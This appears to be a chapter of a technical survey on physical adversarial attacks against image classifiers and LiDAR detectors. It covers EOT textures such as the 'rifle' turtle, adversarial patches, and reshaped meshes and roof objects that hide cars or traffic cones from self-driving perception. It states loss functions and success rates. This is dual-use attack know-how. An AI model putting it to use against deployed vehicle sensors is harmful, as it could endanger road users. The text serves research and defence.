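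Athalye and colleagues dealt with the moving camera by including it in the optimization. Their EOT method averages the attack's success over random views, so it needs the gradient of each view with respect to the texture. They did not have to write a new renderer for this. They modified an existing one so that it also returned the texture coordinates behind each pixel, and used these to write the view as

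$$I = Mx + b .$$

The matrix $M$ has a row for each pixel and a column for each texel. Most of its entries are zero, because a pixel shows only a small part of the texture. A pixel that shows only the background has a row of zeros and takes its colour from $b$. If $G$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the image, the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^{\top}G$.

Suppose two neighbouring texels have red values $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, and one pixel shows a point between them. The camera sees this point from slightly different positions in views A and B, so the weights differ:

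$$I_A = 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 = 0.5, \qquad I_B = 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0.72 .$$

Suppose also that more red raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 2 per unit in view A, which helps the attack, but lowers it by 1 per unit in view B. View A then contributes a gradient of (1.5, 0.5) to the two texels, and view B contributes (−0.2, −0.8). The average gradient is (0.65, −0.15).

A step of size 0.1 along the average changes the texels to 0.465 and 0.785. The pixel in view A becomes redder by 0.045, which raises the log-probability by 0.09. The pixel in view B becomes redder by only 0.001, so the log-probability there barely falls. A step of the same size along view A's gradient alone would have gained 0.25 in view A and lost 0.07 in view B. EOT's averaging therefore produces a smaller gain in view A but avoids most of the loss in view B. A real run balances many views in this way for every texel at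 once.

### The objective and the sampled conditions

The objective for the turtle is the general EOT formula with a specific measure of visible difference:

$$d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big) = \big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2 .$$

LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The penalty applies to rendered views, so a change adds to it only where a viewer could see the change. After each step, the program clips the texels to the valid range from 0 to 1.

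Athalye and colleagues tried four values of the penalty's weight $\lambda$ for each combination of object and target class. They report keeping the texture with the smallest $\lambda$ that still reached 90% adversariality on 100 new views. A smaller $\lambda$ allows more visible changes, so they may have meant the largest $\lambda$.

Each step averaged the loss over 40 views. Computing $M$ and $b$ for a new pose took a lot of computation, so each step reused up to 32 views from the previous step and added at least eight new ones. If a run always replaced exactly eight, a view would stay in use for five steps on average, which is too few for the texture to adapt much to it.

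The prints had to survive more than a change of pose, so Athalye and colleagues sampled additional conditions for them:

| Condition | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance (model units) | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sideways and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Rotation | any | any |
| Plain background, each colour channel | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
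| Added brightness | none listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness factor | none listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Added error in each colour channel | none listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Factor for each colour channel | none listed | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | none listed | 0 to 0.1 |

The ranges for light and colour are very wide. A red value of 0.5 can end up anywhere from nearly 0 to 1 when the extremes coincide. This is a crude way to allow for lamps, cameras and inaccurate printing inks, but it avoids having to measure the printer. The texture has to rely on patterns that survive large colour errors. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of this one, would have let them use smaller changes.

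The furthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, while Lu and colleagues had compared distances that differed by a factor of three. The turtle paper is therefore a much better answer to doubts about angle than to doubts about distance, even though the stop-sign experiments were mainly about distance.

### What the classifier saw

The victim model in every test was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78.0% accuracy on ordinary test images. Athalye and colleagues had white-box access to it.

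They started with flat images, making versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that had to stay adversarial under rotation by up to 22.5°, moderate rescaling, shifts, noise and small brightness changes. Mean adversariality was 96.4%.

They then took ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and chose 20 random target classes for each. They tested each of the resulting 200 adversarial textures on 100 random views. Mean adversariality was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across the 200 objects. Most objects scored high and a minority did much worse, so for some combinations of model and target class, none of the four values of $\lambda$ can have worked well. The paper's text mentions lighting among the simulated conditions, but the published ranges for this test include no lighting or colour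 error, so the 83.4% is best read as a result about pose and background.

The reported colour difference per pixel was also about 100 times as large for the objects as for the flat images, which gives some idea of how much more a texture has to change to work from every angle.

For the physical test, Athalye and colleagues had two objects made with a commercial colour 3D printing process. They picked the target classes at random, and the turtle's was "rifle". They took 100 photographs of each object and counted any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct for the turtle.

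| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated objects (mean) | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 had classified ordinary prints of the same two objects correctly every time, so the patterns must have caused the errors, not the printing or photography. The patterned baseball was less effective than the turtle, but Inception-v3 still classified it correctly in only ten photographs.

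Many of the remaining errors were close to the target. When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", it most often chose "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". It often mistook the baseball for coffee or a bakery. These answers lower the adversariality score, although "revolver" would still serve an attacker who wanted to set off a weapons alarm. The turtle's near misses also suggest that its texture contains features the network associates with guns in general, rather than exploiting one accidental quirk of the "rifle" output.

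The majority vote that Lu and colleagues had recommended would not help against objects like these. Voting works when errors are scattered, but EOT is designed to produce the same error in most frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) examined a related defence, tracking objects from frame to frame as self-driving cars do. Tracking made attacks harder, but carefully designed adversarial examples still succeeded.

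### How far the result goes

In a figure caption, Athalye and colleagues described the turtle as perturbed to classify as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but by their own count it was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also report that the classifier consistently labeled the turtle a rifle in a video. This gives the caption some support, although a video shows only one camera path around the object.

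The 82% is less exact than it looks. If the photographs had been independent random samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 88%, and for the baseball from about 49% to 68%. But the photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and Athalye and colleagues explicitly declined to call the viewpoints "random". Someone who picks views by hand may unintentionally avoid awkward ones, such as a turtle seen from directly below. The result is still convincing, since 98 errors in 100 photographs is far more than selective photography could explain when the ordinary turtle produced none. However, a gap between 82% and another paper's 75% would not be enough to show that one method is better.

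Comparing the turtle's 82% with the simulated 83.4% does not show how much printing weakens the attack. The simulated figure is an average over ten shapes and 200 combinations of shape and target class, while the printed textures were optimized over a wider range of conditions. Athalye and colleagues did not publish a simulated score for the two printed textures, which this comparison would require.

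Two prints are also too few to explain the 23-point gap between the turtle and the baseball. The cause could be the shape, the target class, the print or the photographs.

Every result is for the network whose gradients the designers had used. They didn't test either print on a second classifier or on a detector that has to find the object in a cluttered scene. They concluded that adversarial objects are "a practical concern for real world systems", but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a designer with full access to a classifier can print an object that it misclassifies from most angles. That was still enough to refute the view that changing the angle would always restore the correct classification.

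### The defeat of randomized defences

EOT soon had an effect outside 3D graphics, where several research groups had proposed to protect classifiers by changing each input at random. They reasoned, as Luo and colleagues had with cropping, that an attacker couldn't prepare for a change they couldn't predict. But EOT was designed to handle unknown camera positions, and an unknown random change poses the same mathematical problem.

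Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested this on defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. One defence, by Xie and colleagues, rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and then pads it at random to 331, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had attacked it with a small fixed set of these combinations, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible".

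The attack doesn't have to go through them all. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

so a handful of fresh random samples at each step gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, and the noise evens out over many steps. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and no pixel had to change by more than 8 of 256 brightness levels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten runs out of ten, so luck with the random numbers can't account for the result.

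Applying EOT directly defeated random cropping and rescaling, a defence similar to the crops that Luo and colleagues had used. Another defence switched off neurons at random inside the network. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. Averaging the gradients of ten draws at each step, and fixing a numerical fault, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% at the same limit of 8 brightness levels.

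Some defences also contained operations without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. For these, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real operation in the forward pass and used the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Kato and colleagues had used the same approach in their mesh renderer, which draws hard edges but computes gradients as if they were soft.

Of the nine defences in the study, seven relied on hiding or scrambling their gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Three of the attacks used EOT, so EOT alone does not account for the results. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples and uses no randomness to hide its gradients, held up much better, with 47% accuracy under attack on a set of small images.

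A defender could respond by adding more randomness, and enough of it would work. Athalye and colleagues had already noted in the turtle paper that no adversarial example can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. But that transformation also destroys the rest of the image, and the classifier still has to recognize real objects, which limits how much randomness a defender can add.

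Defences based on random noise kept appearing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as an attack without gradients doing better than one with them. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that some defences hide their gradients without showing the five signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned that their list might be incomplete.

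### From the turtle to the patch

The turtle's designers changed an object while trying to keep it looking like itself. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on the second part. They used a variant of EOT to design a conspicuous round sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen class whatever else is in the picture. The optimization averages over photographs $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

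$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the photograph. There is no penalty for visibility, and no 3D model either. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 looked at a table with a banana on it and reported "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, it reported "toaster" with 99% confidence.

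Brown and colleagues attributed this to classifiers learning to identify the most prominent item in a photograph, because each training photograph has only one label even if it shows several things. They argued that the patch is more prominent than any real object. In their tests, it worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster.

The attacker doesn't need to know the scene, so anyone can print such a patch from a file. Brown and colleagues also went further than the turtle paper on transfer. They designed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth, where it still worked but had to cover more of the image. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They also advised users to keep the sticker within 20° of upright, so this patch isn't fully universal either.

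Patches became a separate research field. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposes a defence with provable guarantees, lists patch attacks on object detection and on the labelling of image regions. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches as a benchmark, so researchers can test a model without running the optimization. An attacker can put a patch on any object, but a flat patch is hidden when the camera moves behind it. A full texture can cover the object from all sides.

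### Does an attacker need a small change?

Justin Gilmer, one of the patch's designers, developed its premise into a general criticism of the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attacker would have to keep a change too small to notice, and could not find a convincing example.

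Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a car to miss a sign can compute a subtle pattern for it, but this takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

Gilmer and colleagues made similar points about other scenarios in the literature. Someone who films a pay-per-view boxing match and streams it illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers don't mind a cropped picture or an odd border. A spammer writes the whole message, so there is no original to stay close to. Attackers can often skip the perturbation and try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues called the "test set attack". A defence that resists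 small perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary images makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues backed this up with an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tested the strongest known defence against small changes to these images, which had withstood many attacks limited to such changes. When they left the digit alone and changed the background as much as they liked, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the model, usually within about six tries and without any knowledge of how it worked.

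Gilmer and colleagues were writing about defences, but their argument also applies to the turtle. A person who wants a camera to report a rifle can hold up a toy rifle. The turtle is useful only if people nearby must not see anything alarming, and for that it only has to look like a harmless turtle, even if its paint differs from the original. The LAB penalty is therefore stricter than most attackers would need. Dropping it gives the optimization more patterns to choose from, so the turtle's success rate probably understates what an attacker could achieve without the penalty. The argument weakens the case for subtle attacks but makes adversarial objects in general look more dangerous.

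Gilmer and colleagues conceded that an inconspicuous attack can be easier to deny and last longer before anyone notices. This seems to be the best security argument for adversarial objects. A strange pattern on a parked van could stay there for months, whereas people notice a fallen stop sign and put it back up.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, stated in the paper that he disagreed with parts of it. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters little for security compared with whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against several models. He thought small perturbations often meet all of these conditions, and he also defended research on them as basic science that may become useful for security later. He wanted researchers to estimate how often attackers will be present when judging whether a defence is worth a loss of ordinary accuracy. In one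 example, a defence was worth that loss only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the experiments. The turtle is unconvincing as a threat to a specific system, and Gilmer and colleagues are right that anyone who claims otherwise bears the burden of proof. It is more convincing as a measurement of classifier error, because the LAB penalty keeps the object recognizable to people. When the classifier labels the turtle a rifle, the mistake is clearly the classifier's. This is less clear when a garish patch covers half the object.

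Not everyone has changed how they describe the subject in response to the criticism. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) took nearly the opposite position in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. They concentrated on imperceptible and inconspicuous examples because they thought these had the clearest potential for malicious use. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still describes adversarial perturbations, when introducing them, as changes that humans can't see.

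## Changing the shape of an object

Athalye and colleagues repainted the turtle but kept its shape. A painted pattern stands out on an object that people expect to be one plain colour, such as a traffic cone, and it has little effect on a laser scanner, which measures distance. Moving the vertices of the mesh instead can avoid both problems, but the gradients are harder to compute and the resulting shape has to be possible to build.

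### How a dent changes the image

The normal of a triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is

$$n = \frac{(v_1-v_2)\times(v_2-v_3)}{\lVert (v_1-v_2)\times(v_2-v_3)\rVert},$$

so moving a corner out of the triangle's plane turns the normal and changes the shading. Suppose the corner is 0.1 away from the opposite side and moves outward by 0.01. The triangle tilts by about 5.7°. In the earlier example with a lamp at 60° to the normal, a tilt towards the lamp reduces the angle to 54.3° and raises the shading, and with it the upper limit on the pixel's brightness, from 0.65 to 0.71. If the lamp were directly in front of the triangle, the same tilt would change the shading by less than half a percent, so dents and bumps have most effect where the light arrives at a slant.

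A vertex usually belongs to about six triangles, so pulling it outward makes a small bump that is brighter on the side facing the light and darker on the other. The bright and dark sides swap when the light moves to the opposite side, whereas a painted dark spot stays dark under any light.

The same movement would tilt a triangle half as tall about twice as far. On a fine mesh, an optimizer can therefore change the brightness a lot with tiny movements, most easily by roughening the surface. Moving a vertex at the outline also changes which pixels show the object, and mesh renderers only approximate that part of the gradient.

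### MeshAdv

Xiao and colleagues wanted to show that shape alone can mislead a classifier. They took 3D models of aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables and sofas from PASCAL3D+ and gave them a uniform colour. For each of these seven classes, they chose 72 combinations of camera and lighting. In each combination, they tried to reshape the object so that it would be classified as each of the other six classes. They attacked Inception-v3 and DenseNet, another ImageNet classifier.

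The loss combines an adversarial part with a penalty on uneven movement:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \big[y'_c \log g_c(I) + (1-y'_c)\log(1-g_c(I))\big] + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{q\in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\rVert^2 .$$

Here $g_c(I)$ is the probability of class $c$, and $y'_c$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. (The paper omits the minus sign. Without it, the formula would drive the classifier away from the target.) The second part is a Laplacian penalty, where $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of vertices connected to it.

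If one vertex with six neighbours moves by 0.01 on its own, each connection counts twice and the penalty is 12 × 0.0001 = 0.0012. If the neighbours move with it by the same amount, those terms are zero. Bending a wing gently therefore adds little to the penalty, and shifting the whole object adds nothing. The penalty does not measure how far the vertices moved, although Xiao and colleagues report it as their distance measure for shape changes.

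With the camera and light fixed, the attack reached the chosen class in 100% of cases for DenseNet and 99.8% for Inception-v3. Even for the hardest target classes, the rate for Inception-v3 was 98.6%. The test on 20 unseen views was much harder, although these came from the same range of horizontal angles as the views used for the optimization:

| Views used for the optimization | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
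|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The widest range is only a sixth of a full turn, and 48% of the attacks succeeded there. The turtle's texture did much better over all directions, but its optimization kept sampling new views, while MeshAdv used a small fixed set. Success was still rising at 15 views, so the low rate may be due more to the number of views than to the limits of changing shape.

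People could still recognize the objects after their meshes were altered. In a study with 49 participants and 3,820 answers, each image appeared for two seconds, and participants then chose between the true class and the attacker's target. They chose the true class 99.29% of the time. The study did not ask whether the objects looked odd, so it does not show that people would overlook the changes.

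Vertices moved most in strongly curved areas near the camera, such as edges. Xiao and colleagues explain that moving a vertex there turns the surface normals a lot. They base this on coloured maps of example meshes and give no correlation figure, but the explanation fits the geometry.

They also attacked the detector YOLOv3 by minimizing the highest probability that any of its boxes gave to the object they wanted to hide. The mesh they reshaped could be a different object. Reshaping a toy rabbit made the detector miss the table under it, and they hid a dog or a bicycle in a photograph in the same way. They present these as examples and don't report success rates.

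### The same mesh in another renderer

The fixed-view results come from the same renderer that supplied the gradients, so Xiao and colleagues rendered the finished meshes again in the ray tracer Mitsuba, with the same camera and lighting. DenseNet assigned a wrong class to 59.8% of these meshes and Inception-v3 to 60.9%. The rate depended on the target class. With Inception-v3, it was 83.3% when the target was "bicycle" and 32.1% when it was "chair". The targeted attack barely transferred to Mitsuba, because the classifiers rarely chose the target class.

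Since the camera and lamps were the same, the loss must come from the rendering. Shadows, bouncing light and the treatment of edges could all contribute, but Xiao and colleagues did not test which mattered. Their table also has no error rate for unaltered meshes in Mitsuba, so the change of renderer may have caused some of the errors on its own.

Making a classifier mislabel an image seems to depend less on the exact shading than making it choose one particular class. The success rate measured with the renderer that supplied the gradients is therefore likely to be higher than the rate with any other renderer or with a camera.

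Targeted attacks worked better when they were tailored to the scene. The attackers first estimated the camera's position by matching the object's silhouette in the Mitsuba image, then the lighting by matching its colours. During the optimization they varied both estimates at random to allow for errors. In Mitsuba images, an altered passenger plane was classified as a "hammerhead" shark, and an altered rabbit hid a chair from an object detector. These are single examples, and the method requires an image of the original object in its final place, plus a mask of its outline.

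### Shapes for laser scanners

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse reflected by an object 7 metres away comes back after about 47 nanoseconds, whatever the object's colour. The sensor also records the strength of the reflection, which paint can affect, but its basic output is a point cloud, a set of positions where pulses hit something.

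A renderer for LiDAR needs no lamps or materials. With the sensor at the origin, a beam in direction $r$ meets the plane of a triangle at

$$p = t\,r, \qquad t = \frac{v\cdot n}{r\cdot n},$$

where $v$ is any corner and $n$ the normal. Moving the corners changes $t$ smoothly as long as the beam still hits the triangle. If the surface directly faces the beam, moving it 1 cm towards the sensor moves the point by 1 cm. If the normal is at 60° to the beam, moving the surface 1 cm along its normal moves the point by 2 cm. But the point can only slide along its beam, so a designer cannot place points freely. When a beam slips past the edge, the point jumps to the background, as a pixel does at a silhouette.

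*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of ray casting for its LiDAR-Adv attack. The method took the beam directions from a real scan of a road, inserted the object and deleted the background points behind it. The attack targeted the perception software of Apollo 2.0, Baidu's driving platform.

Apollo sorts the points into a grid of cells and feeds its neural network eight numbers for each cell, including the count of points, their mean and maximum height, and the strength of the reflections. Moving a point within its cell leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero. LiDAR-Adv instead distributes each point over the eight nearest cells. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives an example with cells of width 1. A point lies 0.2,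 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its cell along the three axes, so the cell receives a share of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 instead of the correct count of 1.

That is a large error, and an object optimized on the wrong features may fail against the real software. Both attacks therefore replace the distance $|u|$ from the cell's centre with a steep curve, which the later paper writes as

$$d(u) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\mu(|u|-\tfrac12)\big).$$

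With $\mu = 20$, the value used in LiDAR-Adv, the share rises above 0.999. But the slope, which was 1 everywhere, falls to 0.013 at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 10 at the cell's boundary. Soft silhouettes involve the same trade-off between an accurate image and a useful gradient. LiDAR-Adv also tried mixing the steep curve with a straight line.

Its loss for hiding an object multiplies the network's confidence by a mask of the object's position and adds

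$$\sum_i \sum_{q\in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_i \lVert \Delta v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is MeshAdv's penalty. The second penalizes large movements even when all the vertices move together, which the first does not.

Starting from a 50 cm cube, LiDAR-Adv hid the object in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation (71%). A gradient-free evolutionary search hid it in 28 (62%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting from a 75 cm cube, LiDAR-Adv succeeded in 23 combinations (51%) and the evolutionary search in 16 (36%). More beams hit the larger cube, which probably makes it harder to hide.

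To test the attack physically, Cao and colleagues optimized one object for many positions and orientations, 3D-printed it and drove past it with a roof-mounted scanner. Apollo's detector missed the object in all 36 frames. It detected a plain box in only 12 of 18 frames, so the scene was not easy even without an adversarial object. Successive frames from one drive also look alike, so 36 frames are much weaker evidence than 36 separate trials.

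### Hiding a car under its cargo

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the car from LiDAR detectors, whereas LiDAR-Adv hides the object itself. They optimized one shape over thousands of vehicles in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, so an attacker would not need to know the scene.

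They began with a sphere of 162 vertices and kept each vertex within 0.7 m of the centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 m vertically, so the object can be as large as a big roof box. They built these limits into the formula for the vertex positions instead of clipping the vertices after each step, because clipping interferes with optimizers that use momentum.

Their smoothness penalty differs from the one in MeshAdv:

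$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lap}} = \sum_i \Big\lVert v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_j \Big\rVert^2 .$$

This smoothing penalty compares each vertex with the average position of its neighbours, so it smooths the surface itself, whereas MeshAdv smooths only the change to the surface. It would therefore penalise the sharp edge of an unaltered wing, which MeshAdv does not, so it suits a sphere better than an aeroplane.

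A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for a car, and the attack has to suppress them all. The adversarial loss is $-\sum \text{IoU}\,\log(1-s)$, where $s$ is a box's confidence and IoU is its overlap with the true box. The sum includes only boxes where both values exceed 0.1. Some detectors have steps without gradients, so Tu and colleagues used an evolutionary search for their main comparison. On the one detector where they tried both methods, the search did about as well as using gradients.

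The object hid 77.3% of cars from the detector PIXOR, 57.5% from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. A car counts as hidden if no box overlaps it by more than 0.7, so the attack also succeeds when a detector reports the car slightly out of place. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked for cars close to the sensor. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, and Tu and colleagues suspect that nearby cars produce too many boxes to suppress.

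An object designed against PointPillars also hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, but one designed against PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars. PIXOR was much harder to attack when it was changed to group points the way PointPillars does, with the rest of the network kept the same.

Ordinary cargo was already a problem. In another test, Tu and colleagues started from everyday objects and moved each vertex by no more than 3 cm. They also retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs and then optimized new objects against the retrained detector:

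| Object on the roof | Unaltered | Optimized | Optimized against the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% |

An optimized couch harmed the retrained detector less than an ordinary couch had harmed the original one. Much of the original detector's weakness therefore came from training data with hardly any loaded roofs. Retraining did not reduce the detector's average precision on normal scenes.

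Tu and colleagues call the object physically realizable, but they tested it only by adding simulated points to real scans. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, say that few such studies share their code or set-ups, and that differences in hardware make comparisons unfair. They rebuilt the rooftop attack in a common framework with public code, and checked it with a 3D-printed object on a small car. They define success as the relative fall in average precision, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%, and their figures can't be compared directly with the share of hidden cars in Tu and colleagues' 2020 study.

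### One object for camera and laser

Many self-driving systems combine camera and LiDAR, partly so that one sensor might detect what the other misses, but changing an object's shape affects both. In the 2021 attack, Cao and colleagues passed the same mesh through Neural 3D Mesh Renderer for the camera and a ray caster for the LiDAR, using the sensors' measured positions to keep the two views consistent. They minimized the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores and counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object.

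They altered a one-metre traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in, and placed each in 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle. Each vertex could move by up to 2 cm along each axis. The cone and the bench escaped detection in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97%, depending on the pair of detectors. Random bumps of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the optimization was essential. An evolutionary search reached 9%, much worse than in the LiDAR-only studies, which suggests that gradients matter more when one shape has to evade two detectors.

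The limit of 2 cm along each axis lets a vertex move up to 3.46 cm in total. Vertices moved between 3.25 and 3.46 cm on average, so nearly all of them ended up close to the limit. With a limit of 0.5 cm, the success rate for the cone fell from 100% to 76%. The optimized cone looks slightly battered, as its designers intended, and 105 people in an online survey generally found it no more suspicious than the original.

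An early full-size physical test used a printed 75 cm cube and only a LiDAR. Apollo detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the camera and the LiDAR with a printed cone at 1:6.67 scale, on a miniature road made of printed paper. They photographed the cone with an iPhone and scaled the LiDAR points up to full size by calculation. The system missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and detected the normal one at 19. All 20 positions were within a 6 cm square, chosen because the normal cone was easiest to detect there.

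In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. The study did not test a full-size object against both sensors at once.

### Shapes that a printer can make

A mesh can be printed only if it is clear which side of its surface is solid. The mesh must therefore be watertight, meaning that it encloses a volume without holes, so every edge joins exactly two triangles. The surface also must not pass through itself, and every wall must be thick enough for the printer to produce and for the material not to break.

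The attacks above move vertices but don't change the connections between them, so a watertight mesh stays watertight. The surface can still intersect itself, however. If both faces of a 3 cm thick board move inward by 2 cm, they pass through each other. The Laplacian penalties don't prevent this, because the two faces are close in space but far apart along the mesh's edges. These penalties also don't measure wall thickness, so a designer has to check it separately or add another term to the loss.

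Cao and colleagues checked their objects with commercial software and measured watertightness, self-intersection and curvature. They report that all the objects were printable. They also penalized shapes that extended below the road. The miniature cone had a print precision of 0.38 mm, or about 2.5 mm at full size, well below the 2 cm movements. For meshes that fail such checks, *RenderBender* mentions marching cubes, an algorithm that rebuilds a closed surface from a volume. The repaired shape differs from the optimized one, so it needs another test against the victim model.

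Designers can also restrict how the mesh moves. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) deforms the whole shape through a surrounding cage, and cites older attacks that limit changes in edge length or curvature. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) moves a small set of "handle" vertices and spreads their movement smoothly over the rest, since moving thousands of vertices freely produces spikes. It targets the collision mesh, the hidden shape that a physics simulator uses to compute contact when a robot learns to handle objects. The same smoothing method would suit an adversarial object, although this attack doesn't need to fool a vision model.

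### Generated and one-sided shapes

*OBJVanish* (2025) changes the text description given to a 3D object generator instead of moving vertices. It optimizes the verb, object and pose in the description until a LiDAR detector's confidence in the result drops, while the generator and detector stay fixed. This allows changes that moving vertices can't make, such as adding a handle or a separate part, and the shapes should remain plausible as long as the generator is good. The paper tests 100 such objects on six detectors. It also reports a test in which people walked towards a parked vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR while one of them carried an object.

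Most designers want an adversarial object to work from every side, but *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes shapes that a detector finds from one direction and misses from another, so that vehicles sharing their detections disagree. One design attaches a panel to the back of a car. In a full-size test, the detector PointPillars missed the car from behind but still found it from the side.

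Another design has two car-sized side panels with an open channel between them, joined by supports thinner than the spacing between the laser beams. From behind, a 1:35 model returned almost no points because the beams went straight through. This test supports the geometry, but it does not show how a detector would respond to the full-size object in traffic.

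## Changing light, material and pose

An attacker can also change the lighting, the surface finish or the object's pose without altering its texture or shape. Lighting, finish and pose each have only a few parameters, and changing one parameter affects many pixels at once, so the attacker has even less freedom than with a texture or a mesh.

### Few parameters, many pixels

Suppose four pixels have loss gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −2, and each may change by up to 0.01. A pixel attack can change each one in whichever direction lowers the loss, for a total decrease of 0.01 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.08. A lamp that brightens or dims all four equally changes the loss by 0.01 × (3 − 2 + 1 − 2) = 0.

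An image of 448 × 448 pixels has about 600,000 colour values. If their gradients all had the same size and random signs, the pixel attack would gain 600,000 units. Changing the lamp would typically gain fewer than 800, because positive and negative gradients would mostly cancel, leaving roughly the square root of 600,000. Real gradients are not random and lamps don't affect all pixels equally, so the actual gap is different, but gradients still cancel in the same way.

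In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured how much freedom the attacker loses. They put a differentiable renderer in front of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-34. The renderer takes a surface normal for each pixel, an environment map, and a BRDF that covers matte and glossy reflection. They attacked 233 images of 3D models that both networks had classified correctly. They chose images that ResNet-34 classified with high confidence, which were probably harder to attack than average. The attacks were untargeted, and no pixel could change by more than 18 of 255 brightness levels.

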